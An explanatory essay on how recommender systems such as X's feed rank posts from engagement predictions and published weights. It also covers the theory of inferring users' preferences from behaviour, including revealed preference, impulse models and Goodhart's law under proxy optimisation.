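# How recommender and personalisation systems infer what users value, and how users and other stakeholders can help set their goals

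## How a recommender system turns behaviour into a ranking

A recommender system is software that selects and orders items for a particular person, such as the posts in a social feed, the next video or the products on a shop's front page. Unlike a search engine, it needs no query. *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (Stray, Halevy and colleagues, 2022) points out that readers cannot search for news they have not yet heard of. The software therefore has to infer what to show them. Recommenders developed from the collaborative filtering systems of the 1990s, and most still work by finding patterns across users, of the form "people who liked this also liked that".

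The system guesses what a user values mainly from engagement, meaning any recorded action on an item, such as a click, a like, a reply, a share or the seconds spent watching. Engagement is a proxy, a measurable stand-in for how much the item is worth to the user, which nobody can measure directly.

### One post's route into a feed

X, formerly Twitter, has published much of its ranking code, so its "For You" feed is a convenient example. Suppose a stranger posts that cyclists should pay road tax, and a viewer named Ruth opens the app a few minutes later. The documentation that X (2026) released in May describes what happens next.

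The system loads Ruth's recent likes, replies and other actions, along with the list of accounts she follows. Then it gathers candidate posts. A store named Thunder supplies recent posts from accounts she follows. Ruth does not follow the stranger, so the road-tax post has to come through Phoenix, a model that searches the whole platform. One half of Phoenix converts Ruth's history into a vector, which is a long list of numbers, and the other half converts each post into a vector. The system measures the similarity between Ruth's vector and a post's vector by multiplying them entry by entry and adding up the products. The posts with the highest totals become candidates.

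A few thousand posts get this far on each request, according to JOPR's *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blogger's AI-assisted walk-through of the code X released in August 2026. Filters remove duplicates, old posts, posts Ruth has already seen, and posts that come from accounts she has muted or contain words she has muted.

Next, a transformer, the kind of neural network that underlies chatbots, estimates the probability that Ruth will take each of a list of actions on each remaining post. These include liking, replying to or reposting the post and following its author, but also marking the post "not interested", reporting it, and muting or blocking its author. The May documentation lists fifteen such actions, and JOPR counted about sixty separate predictions in the August code. The network compares each post with Ruth's history alone, so its predictions for one post do not depend on the other candidates.

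### The ranking formula

A ranking formula then condenses the predictions into one number per post:

**score = Σ (weight × predicted probability)**

A post's score is the sum over all the actions, and posts with higher scores appear higher in the feed. Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues (2024) drew on a workshop with staff from seven large platforms for *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking*, which describes the same linear structure as typical of the industry, often with hundreds of extra terms. A model trained on past behaviour estimates the probabilities, and the company chooses the weights.

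In spring 2023, Twitter published the weights in its recommendation algorithm. Landian News' *Twitter Updates Recommendation Algorithm Weights Under Elon Musk's Leadership* gives the revised figures as 0.5 for a like, 1 for a retweet and 13.5 for a reply. A blog's copy of the same file, *Twitter Ranking Factors & Process 2023* (2023), also lists 75 for a reply that the post's author then engages with, −74 for negative feedback and −369 for a report.

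In this example, the road-tax post competes with a photograph of a bicycle that Ruth's friend has just restored. The probabilities below are invented, and the example leaves out the remaining terms.

| Action | Weight | Photograph: probability | Photograph: contribution | Road-tax post: probability | Road-tax post: contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 20% | 0.100 | 4% | 0.020 |
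| Retweet | 1 | 2% | 0.020 | 1% | 0.010 |
| Reply | 13.5 | 1% | 0.135 | 8% | 1.080 |
| Negative feedback | −74 | 0.1% | −0.074 | 0.5% | −0.370 |
| **Score** | | | **0.181** | | **0.740** |

Although Ruth is five times more likely to like the photograph, the road-tax post scores about four times as high. Nearly all of its score comes from the reply term, which counts a furious reply the same as a grateful one. With a reply weight of 1, the photograph would rank first, scoring 0.056 against −0.260 for the road-tax post. The penalty for negative feedback offers some protection, but Ruth's chance of giving such feedback on the road-tax post would have to rise from 0.5% to about 1.3% before the photograph overtook it. These numbers are invented, but 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026) covers research on X's live feed that suggests a similar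 pattern.

### Adjustments, logging and retraining

After computing the sum, the system adjusts the ranking in several ways. In the August 2026 code, as JOPR describes it, a second post by the same author keeps 62.5% of its score, a third 43.75%, and so on down to a floor of 25%. Posts from accounts the viewer does not follow keep 75%, as do replies and reposts from accounts the viewer follows. One little-seen post by an author with fewer than 1,000 followers can be moved up to around fifteenth place, and another step spreads out similar posts. The system shows thirty-five posts but selects fifty, because a separate visibility check may remove some as spam or gore. The ad-placement software can then reorder the remaining posts to keep ads away from unsuitable ones.

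Suppose Ruth sees the road-tax post near the top and writes an irritated reply. X adds the reply to the history that Phoenix uses to pick her next candidates, and engineers train later models on records like it. An irritated reply counts as a successful prediction in those records. The records are also skewed, because they include Ruth's reactions only to posts the system showed her. Cunningham and colleagues warn that the true relation between an item's quality and its engagement is hard to recover from only the items that were shown.

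This loop limits what anyone can learn by reading a formula. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?*, the Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan notes that Twitter's 2023 code multiplied the scores of paying subscribers' posts by two to four. Their reach may not have grown by the same factor, because reach depends on how users respond and how the system then responds to those users. He adds that the training data matter much more than the code, and that two different algorithms trained on the same data will behave more alike than one algorithm trained on two different datasets.

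### What X has published

Twitter first released its code on 31 March 2023. According to *What can we learn from Twitter's open source algorithm*, from NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics, the former Facebook data scientist Jeff Allen found the weights in an accompanying readme file, not in the code itself. Narayanan said no major social media platform had published its engagement formula before. Twitter withheld most of the code for detecting rule-breaking posts, as well as the trained models and the user data, which it could not release without violating privacy. Outsiders therefore could not work out why a particular person had seen a particular tweet.

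Elon Musk, the company's owner, had promised regular updates. Social Media Today's *X shares new insights into transparency and shadowbanning* (2026) reports that none came, although Narayanan noticed at least one revision to the file of weights soon after the release. In January 2026 Musk promised a new release every four weeks, and X posted a rebuilt system on 20 January, according to PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* (2026). The May documentation explained the new structure but gave no weights. In it, X said it had removed "every single hand-engineered feature" from the system, but this refers to the model's inputs, and people still set the weights by hand.

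X published the weights on 13 August 2026, in a release that made its public codebase ten to fifteen times larger, according to Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms*, which cites TechCrunch. Antipov (2026), in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз*, lists them: still 0.5 for a like and 1 for a repost, but 5 for a reply, 20 for sharing a post by copying its link, −43.2 for "not interested" and −234 for a report. Each weight multiplies the predicted probability that the viewer will take that action, not a count of how many others have taken it. The day after the release, X added a note to correct readers who had divided 234 by 0.5 and concluded that one report cancels 468 likes. A report is on average more than a thousand times less probable than a like, and a rare action needs a large weight to have much effect on the score. A weight therefore reflects both how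 much X thinks an action matters and how rarely it happens, so nobody can infer the first from the published number without knowing the second.

Ruth's two posts score closer together under the August weights. With the same invented probabilities, and "not interested" standing in for all negative feedback, the road-tax post scores 0.214 and the photograph 0.127. Adjustments then reverse the order if Ruth and her friend follow each other. JOPR found that the reply weight rises from 5 to 20 for original posts between people who follow each other, which raises the photograph's score to 0.277. The road-tax post, which is from a stranger, loses a quarter of its score and drops to 0.161.

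Another change works in the opposite direction, because the August code gives each predicted second of viewing a weight of 0.004. The 2023 formula did not predict how long a viewer would pause over a post while scrolling, and Narayanan had welcomed this because people stop to stare at trashy content that they would never choose to share. Taken at face value, thirty predicted seconds would add 0.12, slightly more than the photograph gets from Ruth's 20% chance of liking it, though JOPR cautions against reading the coefficients as an exchange rate.

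These figures may be out of date. In October 2026 Musk announced two further changes, which Tom's Guide's *Elon Musk just changed X's algorithm* describes as a move away from relying mainly on likes, reposts and replies. Commenters on the Slashdot story objected that outsiders cannot confirm that X runs the published code.

### Four meanings of "optimise"

Cunningham and colleagues distinguish four levels at which a platform could "optimise for engagement". *Topline objectives* are the aggregate figures by which a company or team judges itself, such as revenue or the number of daily users. *Holdback objectives* are team goals over six to twelve months, measured against a holdback, a randomly chosen group of users who did not receive the new features. *Launch objectives* are the criteria for releasing a single change, usually after a test of one or two weeks that tracks clicks, impressions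 and similar counts. *Value function objectives* are the terms of the ranking formula itself, such as the predicted probability of a click.

Suppose an engineer at X wants to raise the weight on replies in the value function. A two-week test will show whether people click and reply more, and the results will probably look good. Only the holdback can show whether, some months later, people have tired of arguing and open the app less. Platforms have seen short and long tests of the same change give conflicting results in this way. The engineer also cannot simply calculate which weights would be best for retention, meaning whether people keep coming back. Cunningham and colleagues report no consensus on how to do this, because experiments can try only a few of the possible combinations, and in ordinary usage data the effect of the weights is mixed up with differences between users.

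So a company can sincerely not want people to fight and still rank posts with a formula that gives replies a weight of 13.5.

### Behaviour, answers and considered wishes

None of the four levels determines whether Ruth is better off. That depends on what she wants, and "wants" has three senses that are easy to confuse. Suppose she spends forty minutes in bed watching clips of drivers shouting at cyclists. Her *revealed preference*, what an observer would infer from her actions, is for more such clips. When asked the next morning, she says she would rather see videos about bicycle repair, which is her *stated preference*. Her *reflective preference* is what she would want on consideration, with adequate information and self-control. She might want mostly repair videos, a few clips of shouting drivers because they are funny, and no videos after eleven o'clock.

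Behaviour and questionnaire answers are only indirect evidence of a reflective preference, and both can mislead. Ruth's forty minutes may reflect a lapse she regrets, and economists have formal models of such inconsistent preferences. She may also have given the answer that sounds respectable, when in fact she would never sit through a repair video. Platforms know that what people do can differ from what they say they like. In a 2018 post that Cunningham and colleagues quote, Mark Zuckerberg wrote that people engage more with content close to the limit of what Facebook allows "even when they tell us afterwards they don't like the content".

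Platforms also have signals other than engagement. A quality score rates an item, for instance as informative or as spam, regardless of who is viewing it. An item-level survey collects a viewer's opinion of one item just shown, such as whether it was worth their time. A user-level survey covers a person's experience of the service as a whole, or their attitudes. A user control is a setting or button that changes what appears later, such as following, muting or "see less like this". X's formula already uses some controls, since "not interested" and "mute" are among the actions it predicts.

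Choosing among these signals raises two questions. How can the people running the system find out what users value, when clicks and answers are both imperfect guides? And who decides what the system should serve? Knowing Ruth's reflective preferences perfectly would not settle the second question, because other people also have a stake in her feed. Stray and colleagues include users, content producers, the platform and people who never use the service among the stakeholders. They also argue that listing harms to prevent does not remove the need to decide what the system should serve. The system still has to rank true news, and a rule against promoting false news does not determine which true story should come first. At X, the company makes that choice. Its head of product, Keith Coleman, told TechCrunch in August that its engineers would consider code changes submitted by the public.

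## Theory: when behaviour reveals what people value

Paul Samuelson introduced the idea of revealed preference in economics in 1938. If a shopper takes an orange when she could have had an apple, the economist concludes that she prefers the orange. This let economists study demand without measuring what shoppers think or feel. Platforms have a similar reason to rely on it, since they have enormous records of behaviour but very few direct reports of satisfaction.

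### What the assumption requires

Choices reveal what people value only if they are consistent. A shopper who chooses an orange over an apple on Monday and the apple over the orange on Tuesday violates a standard test of consistency, the weak axiom of revealed preference. Sensible people can violate it too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a dinner guest, Erna, who politely takes nothing when the fruit basket holds only one last apple, but would take the apple if the basket also held an orange. She likes apples just as much in both cases, but an observer who records only the fruit on offer and what she takes, without considering manners, will find her preferences incoherent.

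Even consistent choices can give a false picture of what people value. Lazar, Thorburn and colleagues (2025), who propose building recommenders from the language models behind chatbots, argue that behaviour matches reflective preferences only when people have adequate information, a rich enough set of options and sufficient self-control. Ruth often lacks all three. She cannot tell from a thumbnail whether a video is any good, she cannot pick a repair video that the feed never showed her, and her self-control may be low at half past eleven at night. Some of her values may not correspond to any choice at all. For example, she may want a public sphere that supports democratic debate, but she cannot express that by clicking on a post.

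Dietrich and List (2012), in *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics*, define behaviourism as the view that preferences are only a way of redescribing what people do. They defend mentalism, which holds that preferences are real but unobservable, like electrons. For a behaviourist, the forty minutes Ruth spent watching shouting drivers cannot misrepresent her preferences, because her preferences are only a description of what she does. The view that a feed could predict her perfectly and still serve her badly therefore assumes mentalism.

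### Any goal fits any behaviour

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that no amount of behavioural data is enough on its own to recover the preferences that cause the behaviour. They model a person as two parts. A *reward function* represents what she values by scoring every action in every situation. A *planner* turns those values into actions, and includes all her biases and mistakes. An observer sees only her *policy*, meaning what she does in each situation, and has to infer a planner and a reward function that would together produce it.

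Many different pairs produce the same policy. Here are four accounts of Ruth's forty minutes in bed:

| Account | What Ruth values | How she turns values into actions |
|---|---|---|
| Contented | Whatever she in fact watches | Picks what she values most |
| Tempted | Mostly repair videos | Often gives in to whatever is most gripping |
| Perverse | Anything except what she in fact watches | Reliably picks what she values least |
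| Empty | Nothing | Acts as she does regardless of values |

Once fully specified, all four predict exactly the same behaviour, tonight and in any experiment X might run. The general proof pairs any reward function with a planner that ignores it and outputs the observed policy, so any set of values is compatible with any behaviour. More logs would not help, because Armstrong and Mindermann already assume that the observer knows the policy perfectly.

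A wrong guess about what a person values could lead to a much worse result for them. *Regret* is the gap between the best result someone could have had and the result they got. If an assistant does not know a person's values, then whatever it does, there is some set of values for which the regret is at least half of the worst possible.

Occam's razor, the rule of preferring the simplest account that fits, does not solve this problem, although scientists use it to choose among the countless curves that pass through the same points. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward function. Since any pair that fits reproduces Ruth's behaviour, its program cannot be much shorter than a program for the behaviour alone. The contented, perverse and empty accounts all come close to that minimum, because each needs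 only the behaviour and a few extra lines of code. The tempted account needs more, because it has to specify how strongly each weakness acts on her. A full account of human error would also have to include details such as the finding, in one line of research, that the last digits of people's social security numbers affected what they would pay for goods, apparently more strongly for chocolate than for wine.

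This part of the argument is less secure than the proof, because Armstrong and Mindermann only conjecture that the sensible account is longer. They concede that program length depends on the programming language, and someone could design a language in which the sensible account takes a single character. But the perverse account is a problem even without the conjecture. Any account of Ruth, however sensible, can be altered by reversing both her values and her planner, so that the planner seeks out what she values least. Her behaviour stays the same and the two minus signs add almost nothing to the program, so simplicity cannot establish even whether she loves or hates the clips.

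The contented account is the purest form of the revealed-preference assumption. Armstrong and Mindermann consider that assumption often an acceptable approximation. Their result shows that the data give no reason to prefer it to its rivals, though it may still be true. X can predict Ruth's next click equally well under all four accounts. The differences between them matter when someone wants to serve Ruth better than she would serve herself by following her habits.

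### Breaking the tie

People guess each other's wishes every day, and their guesses often agree, so they must have some way to choose between explanations that fit the same behaviour equally well. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people share *normative assumptions*, which are beliefs about what others are likely to want and what counts as a mistake. These beliefs do not come from observation alone. A programmer can write such assumptions into software.

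In *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015) had already done this for false beliefs and for a bias called hyperbolic discounting. A person with this bias divides the value of a reward *d* days away by 1 + *kd*, where *k* measures her impatience. She may prefer $100 now to $110 tomorrow, but also prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days. On day 30, she changes her mind and takes the $100.

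A simulated person walks through a small grid of streets looking for lunch. A "naive" walker takes the shortest route to the vegetarian cafe but goes into a doughnut shop on the way. A "sophisticated" walker foresees the temptation and takes a longer route that avoids the shop. The software then infers which combinations of preferences, beliefs and biases could explain a given route.

In one test, the walker ate at the doughnut shop twice and at the cafe once, taking the long way round to reach the cafe. A simple count favours doughnuts, but the model gave a 59% probability that the walker preferred the cafe, because the detour makes sense as an attempt to avoid temptation. Of fifty human judges who saw the same trips, 54% also chose the cafe. This is weak support for the model, since both figures are close to 50% and an even split is within the judges' margin of error of seven points either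 way. Another experiment gave a clearer result. When 120 people already had evidence that the walker liked the cafe and knew the area, they rated giving in to temptation, or avoiding it, as the best explanation of the routes. Without that background, other participants more often thought that the walker had a false belief, such as not knowing that a nearer doughnut shop was open, or simply preferred one shop to another.

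This work does not refute the impossibility result, because Evans and colleagues considered only walkers who pursue what they value, with some random error and perhaps some impatience. They did not consider a walker who reliably seeks out food he hates, so no route could be evidence of one. This restriction is reasonable, but the researchers assumed it rather than inferring it from the data. Their human judges presumably share the assumption, so agreement with the judges does not test it.

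Information about how someone decides can help too. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice, who holds a very strong poker hand against Bob and decides to call. She may want the money and be judging her chances from the cards, or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win and be judging her chances from his confident manner. If Alice were a computer program, we could read her code to see which she uses, provided the names in the code mean what they appear to mean. The nearest equivalent with Ruth is to ask her. But her answers are also behaviour, and they are evidence of her values only if she knows what she values and reports it honestly. Statistical work on platform logs relies on a similar assumption when it treats one action, such as pressing "show me less of this", as an anchor for what users value.

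### Impulse and reflection in one viewer

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, applied this approach to scrolling. They asked what happens when a platform wants its users to be happy but can observe only how long they stay. They compared the platform to a party host who sees that a guest has emptied a bowl of potato chips and refills it. The guest may have hoped the host would move the bowl out of reach. If the bowl had held salad, refilling it would have been fine.

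The model divides a user into an impulsive "system 1" and a reflective "system 2". Applied to Ruth, it works as follows:

1. System 2 decides whether to open the app. It has a fair idea of how her visits usually go, and it opens the app only if it expects her to gain overall.
2. While Ruth still has a use for the app, each item is worth *v* to her on average. Each item also costs her 1, the value of what she could have done elsewhere in the same time, so her net gain is *v* − 1.
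3. After each item, there is a probability *q* that she would still gain from another. Otherwise she has had enough, and any further items are worth nothing to her.
4. There is a probability *p* that the item appeals to system 1, in which case she moves on to the next one without deciding anything. If it does not, system 2 regains control and closes the app once she has had enough.

Kleinberg and colleagues call *q* the "span" of the content and *p* its "moreishness".

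A visit therefore has a useful part and an overrun. The useful part lasts 1/(1 − *q*) items on average, each bringing a net gain of *v* − 1. The overrun includes a first extra item with probability *p*, a second with probability *p*², and so on, and these add up to *p*/(1 − *p*) items. Each one costs her 1 and gives her nothing. Putting the two parts together:

**expected session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)**

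**expected net benefit = (v − 1)/(1 − q) − p/(1 − p)**

Suppose that *q* is 0.9 and *v* is 1.5. The useful part then averages ten items and brings a net gain of 5, and only the overrun depends on *p*:

| Moreishness (p) | Useful items | Overrun | Session length | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 10 | 1 | 11 | 4 |
| 0.8 | 10 | 4 | 14 | 1 |
| 5/6 | 10 | 5 | 15 | 0 |
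| Above 5/6 | – | – | 0 (she quits) | 0 |

If an engineer raises *p* from 0.5 to 0.8, sessions grow by 27%, from 11 items to 14, and the engineer may well report a success even though Ruth's benefit has fallen by three quarters. Sessions are longest at the value of *p* where she gains nothing, and if *p* rises any further she stops opening the app. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that this happens whatever the values of *q* and *v*, as long as Ruth would use the app in the first place and the platform changes only *p*. They suggest that this could explain why some of the heaviest users suddenly delete their accounts.

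Sessions could also reach 14 items for a better reason. If *p* stays at 0.5 and *q* rises to about 0.923, Ruth gets 13 useful items and wastes time on only one, and her benefit rises from 4 to 5.5. We cannot distinguish this improvement from the harmful change by session length alone, because session length depends on both *p* and *q*, which are hidden.

### When engagement and benefit move together

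An engineer can change *p* only indirectly, by changing the mix of content, for example by showing more sport, shorter videos or more posts from strangers. Each mix has some moreishness (*p*), span (*q*) and value (*v*), which she does not observe. The *content manifold* is the set of all combinations of *p*, *q* and *v* that the platform's content can produce. Its shape determines whether optimising for engagement helps or hurts users.

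If a platform can lengthen sessions only by raising *q* and *v*, engagement and benefit rise together. If it can lengthen them only by raising *p*, engagement rises while benefit falls. Real content probably mixes the two, because gripping videos are often good as well. Suppose value rises with moreishness, so that *v* = 1.5 + 0.4*p*, and *q* stays at 0.9. Ruth's benefit climbs from 5 when *p* is 0 to 6 when *p* is 0.5. It then falls to zero near *p* = 0.9, where sessions reach their maximum of about nineteen items. A platform that removed everything moreish would leave her worse off than one that kept a moderate amount.

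Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when the most engaging content is not the most beneficial, it must either be more moreish or have a longer span and a lower value per item. A long series of tutorials on a job that one good video could explain is an example of the second case. Even if Ruth never acts on impulse, ten items worth 1.5 each give her a net benefit of 5, while twenty items worth 1.2 each give her 4. When no content is very moreish and all of it has about the same value, maximising engagement comes close to maximising benefit.

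To find out which kind of content it has, a platform needs information beyond session length. It could ask people how long they want to stay. If they want to see ten items but see fourteen, the overrun of four implies a *p* of 0.8. It could also insert suggested breaks, since many people leaving at a break would suggest that they had been staying on impulse. Comparing satisfaction after long and short sessions is riskier. In the example with *p* at 0.8, Ruth's average benefit is about 1.1 from a twenty-item session and −0.3 from a ten-item one, because a very long session usually means she had a lot of use for the app that day. The platform could conclude that long sessions are good for her, when lowering *p* would help her more.

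A model like this can prove that a platform may harm users even when its only aim is their welfare, but it cannot show how common that harm is. Kleinberg and colleagues do not estimate *p*, *q* or *v* for any real service, so their results leave open whether X is more like potato chips or salad. They also assume that items are independent draws from an unchanging pool and that users' tastes never change in response to what they see. When they tried a version in which each item is worth slightly less than the one before, they found qualitatively similar behaviour.

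Lerman (2026), in *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms*, argues that systems that learn from behaviour will tend to favour content that provokes fast emotional reactions. These reactions are more frequent than considered judgements and more alike from one person to the next, which makes them easier to predict. The argument is plausible but conceptual, and she does not test it on a platform.

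### What else Ruth could be doing

In the worked example, Ruth's alternative to scrolling is always worth 1 per item, but real alternatives vary a great deal. *Recommendation and Temptation* (Anwar, Dhillon and Schoenebeck, 2025) shows how much these alternatives matter. In its model, each option has an *enrichment*, which is what the user really gets out of it, and a *temptation*, its immediate pull. People choose the option with the highest weighted average of the two. The scores below are invented, with a weight of one quarter on enrichment and three quarters on temptation.

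| Option | Enrichment | Temptation | Choice score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow repair lesson | 8 | 2 | 3.5 |
| Lively bicycle restoration | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Shouting drivers | 1 | 8 | 6.25 |
| Off the app: online gambling | 0 | 6 | 4.5 |
| Off the app: revising for an exam | 9 | 3 | 4.5 |

If Ruth would otherwise gamble, the platform should recommend the restoration video, which holds her attention and has a value of 5 to her. She would ignore the repair lesson and gamble. If she would otherwise revise, the platform should recommend the repair lesson because she will ignore it and revise, which has a value of 9. The video would do harm by drawing her away from revising. Gambling and revising have the same choice score, so her clicks are identical in both cases. The platform can learn which situation she is in only from information outside the app, which Anwar and colleagues suggest collecting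 through brief surveys.

Extra recommendations can also harm users. In the standard theory, an extra suggestion is harmless because the user can ignore it. Here, if the platform adds the shouting drivers to the list, Ruth picks them every time and gets 1. Kleinberg and colleagues reach a related conclusion in an extension of their model. If each thumbnail has a 20% chance of triggering an impulsive click, a row of five has a 67% chance of triggering at least one.

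Anwar and colleagues propose that the platform recommend whichever item gives the user the highest expected enrichment. For each item, this is the average of the item's enrichment if she accepts it and the enrichment of her outside option if she does not, weighted by the probability of each outcome. They prove that no strategy does better when the platform knows everything except which outside option is currently available.

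They also ran simulations with 1,000 artificial users and 250 items, in which the rule beat four simpler methods. Among the simpler methods, ranking by clicks served users better than ranking purely by enrichment when the platform's items were generally more enriching than the alternatives elsewhere, because users who were shown the most enriching items ignored them and left. One of the paper's authors similarly kept a DVD of *Lawrence of Arabia* for four months and returned it unwatched, then finally saw the film on a fifteen-hour flight.

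A further test used real film ratings from the MovieLens website, but the data did not include which films people had been offered or turned down. The researchers simulated those choices, assumed that the ratings measured pure enrichment, and tested their rule in a simulation built from the resulting estimates. Success in this test supports the mathematics more than the assumptions about psychology. The method also depends on a normative assumption of the kind Armstrong and Mindermann describe, namely that people give more weight to enrichment when they rate something than when they choose it.

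### Which self counts

Kleinberg and colleagues explicitly adopt the view that system 2's preferences are the person's "actual" preferences, and every benefit figure above depends on this. If system 1's enjoyment also counted, the four items Ruth watches after she has had enough would not be a pure loss.

Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, object to this way of thinking. Behavioural economists often try to "purify" preferences by working out what a person would choose without bias or error. The critics argue that this treats a person as a rational agent trapped inside a psychological shell, and assumes the inner agent is rational without explaining how it thinks. If we took away Ruth's tiredness, boredom and curiosity about other people's quarrels, it is far from obvious that a calmer Ruth with settled opinions about videos would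 remain.

Research on how people form preferences gives the objection some support. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a view that people often construct their overall preferences when asked for them, and that context and framing influence the result. Ruth's breakfast request for repair videos may therefore depend on its circumstances as much as her midnight clicks do.

*The econ within or the econ above* defends purification without assuming an inner agent. It relies on structural rationality, which concerns whether a person's attitudes fit together. Ruth watches the clips, regrets watching them and resolves to stop. Those attitudes conflict, and purifying her preferences would mean removing the conflict. This approach avoids the dubious psychology of a hidden reasoning process, but it may not settle what Ruth prefers, because she could become coherent by giving up either the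 clips or the regret.

Even a complete list of a person's wishes might not settle what she values overall. Philosophers since Plato have compared conflict within a person to conflict among citizens, and the comparison can also be made mathematically. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a proof that no rule for combining someone's preferences on separate aspects of a choice can meet four plausible conditions and also guarantee a complete and consistent overall ranking.

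A company that disregards Ruth's clicks for her own good could be accused of paternalism, since it seems to be telling her how to live. Anwar and colleagues compare their approach to libertarian paternalism, the idea that institutions may steer people towards better choices while leaving them free to choose otherwise. But they argue that their recommender is not really paternalistic, because it pursues a goal the user already has and adds no moral aims. Ranking by clicks also serves one side of Ruth at the expense of the other, so a platform has no neutral option.

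They suggest letting users choose at the start between their system and an engagement-based one, and predict that users would always choose theirs, because the reflective self would be choosing. That prediction depends on when users are asked. If the app offered Ruth the same choice at midnight, halfway through a clip, she might choose the engagement-based system.

People give better evidence of what they value when they accept some inconvenience to restrain themselves, such as walking a longer route to avoid a doughnut shop. If Ruth sets a timer that locks the app at eleven, she is treating her later impulse to use it as a problem, and the company can respect that without a theory of her true self. It would still have to let her change the setting, because reflective choices can also be mistaken, as when someone sincerely orders *Lawrence of Arabia* but doesn't watch it.

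## Theory: what happens when a proxy is optimised

A platform that cannot observe what Ruth values has to rank posts by something it can measure. In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart warned that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it". *Embedded Agency* (2019) quotes this remark in a survey of problems in designing intelligent systems. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern popularised a simpler version, now called Goodhart's law: a measure stops being reliable once people start aiming for it. On a feed, the regularity is that posts with higher scores tend to be worth more to the viewer. It can break down even when nobody is trying to cheat, because the platform picks the posts with the highest scores.

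### Picking the highest scores

Write a post's score as S = V + E, where V is its value to Ruth and E is the error, meaning whatever else moves the score. Suppose V and E follow bell-shaped normal distributions and both average zero. Then:

**expected value of a post with score s = s × Cov(V, S) / Var(S)**

Var(S), the variance, measures how widely scores are spread. Cov(V, S), the covariance, measures how far value and score rise and fall together.

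If value and error are independent and each has a variance of 1, the covariance of value and score is 1 and the variance of the score is 2. A post's expected value is therefore half its score, so a post that scores 4 has an expected value of 2. The other 2 points are expected error, because a post with an extreme score usually has high error as well as high value. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, call this the regressional form of the law. *Embedded Agency* gives the example of choosing basketball players by height alone.

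This does little harm on its own. A higher score still means a higher expected value, so the platform should still show the top-scoring post first, and an engineer who knows how large the errors are can correct for them by halving every score. But the score is a much worse guide to differences in value among the highest-scoring posts. Its correlation with value is 0.71 across all posts and only 0.27 among those that score above 4, about one in 430. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, proved that with normal distributions this correlation shrinks towards zero as the cutoff score rises, even while the expected value of the selected posts keeps growing. They call this case "benign".

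Error in a proxy score becomes harmful when the platform compares posts whose scores are not equally reliable. Suppose the error has a variance of 3 for quarrels and one third for repair videos, while value has a variance of 1 for both. A quarrel that scores 4 then has an expected value of 1, and a repair video that scores 2 has an expected value of 1.5. Ranking by raw score puts the quarrel first.

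Error can also be correlated with value. For example, the posts that draw the most replies from Ruth may often be posts she would rather not have seen. If value has a variance of 1, error has a variance of 4, and their covariance is −1.5, then each extra point of value comes with an average drop of 1.5 points in error, so better posts get lower scores on average. The covariance of value and score is 1 − 1.5 = −0.5 and the variance of the score is 1 + 4 − 3 = 2, so a post's expected value is minus a quarter of its score. A post that scores 4 has an expected value of −1, and selecting more strongly for high scores makes Ruth's feed worse.

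If the distributions are normal, however, this failure would be fairly easy to detect. Expected value then changes linearly with the score, so a score that is misleading for the top posts is also misleading for the rest, and users' honest answers about a random sample of posts would reveal the problem. A proxy that works on average can fail at the top only if the distributions are not normal.

### Heavy tails

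Under a normal distribution, extremes are so rare that a score of 4 is more likely to combine a value near 2 with an error near 2 than to come from one very large error. Under a heavy-tailed distribution, such as a power law, very large errors are uncommon but not negligible, so an extreme score is likely to come from a single extreme error and is almost no evidence about value.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, analysed a case in which an item's score is its value plus an independent error. Value is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the error follows a power law. As the platform becomes more selective, the expected value of the selected items rises at first, then falls, eventually returning to 0.5, the same as choosing at random. They also derived a rough limit on how selective a platform can safely be when errors are heavy-tailed.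 If score and value have a correlation of 0.9, it should select at least the top 49% of items. To select only the top 1% safely, it would need a correlation of 0.99995. By comparison, X selects fifty posts from a few thousand candidates, or one or two per cent.

That limit does not apply if value has the heavier tail because a few posts are worth vastly more than the rest. El-Mhamdi and Hoang show that choosing the highest scores then works extremely well. How errors relate to value also matters. Majka and El-Mhamdi constructed an example in which large errors tend to occur on items of low value, and the value of the selected items falls towards its minimum. In that example, a lighter tail makes the value fall faster. Doubling the bar cuts the expected value to a quarter with one tail and to an eighth with a lighter one.

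These mathematical results don't establish whether the errors on real feeds are heavy-tailed. Majka and El-Mhamdi call for measurements. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) measured the errors of reward models, the programs that score a chatbot's answers during training. They found that the errors looked light-tailed, but warn that other sources of reward may differ.

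El-Mhamdi and Hoang also simulated a tiny recommender. Each item is a number. The user has an underlying taste of 0.2, but her taste at any moment is a weighted average of 0.2 and everything she has watched so far. After each item she reports whether she would like a higher or a lower number, and the software moves its next recommendation in that direction. The researchers generated 100,000 versions of the software, which differed in how far they moved the recommendation, and scored them on how closely 100 items matched the user's taste at the time. The test for choosing a version contained one mistake, which was to give her underlying taste the weight of 50 watched items when its true weight was 5. The test therefore underestimated how much watching items changed her taste.

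Test scores had a correlation of 0.8 with scores under the true weight. But the version with the best test score got only 986 points under the true weight, while the best available version got 56,539. Part of this gap comes from the scoring formula, which gives 100,000 points for a single perfect match and about 100 for a miss of 0.1. The simulation shows that choosing the top scorer on a well-correlated test can lead to a terrible system, but not how often that happens.

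### Systems that can gain by changing the user

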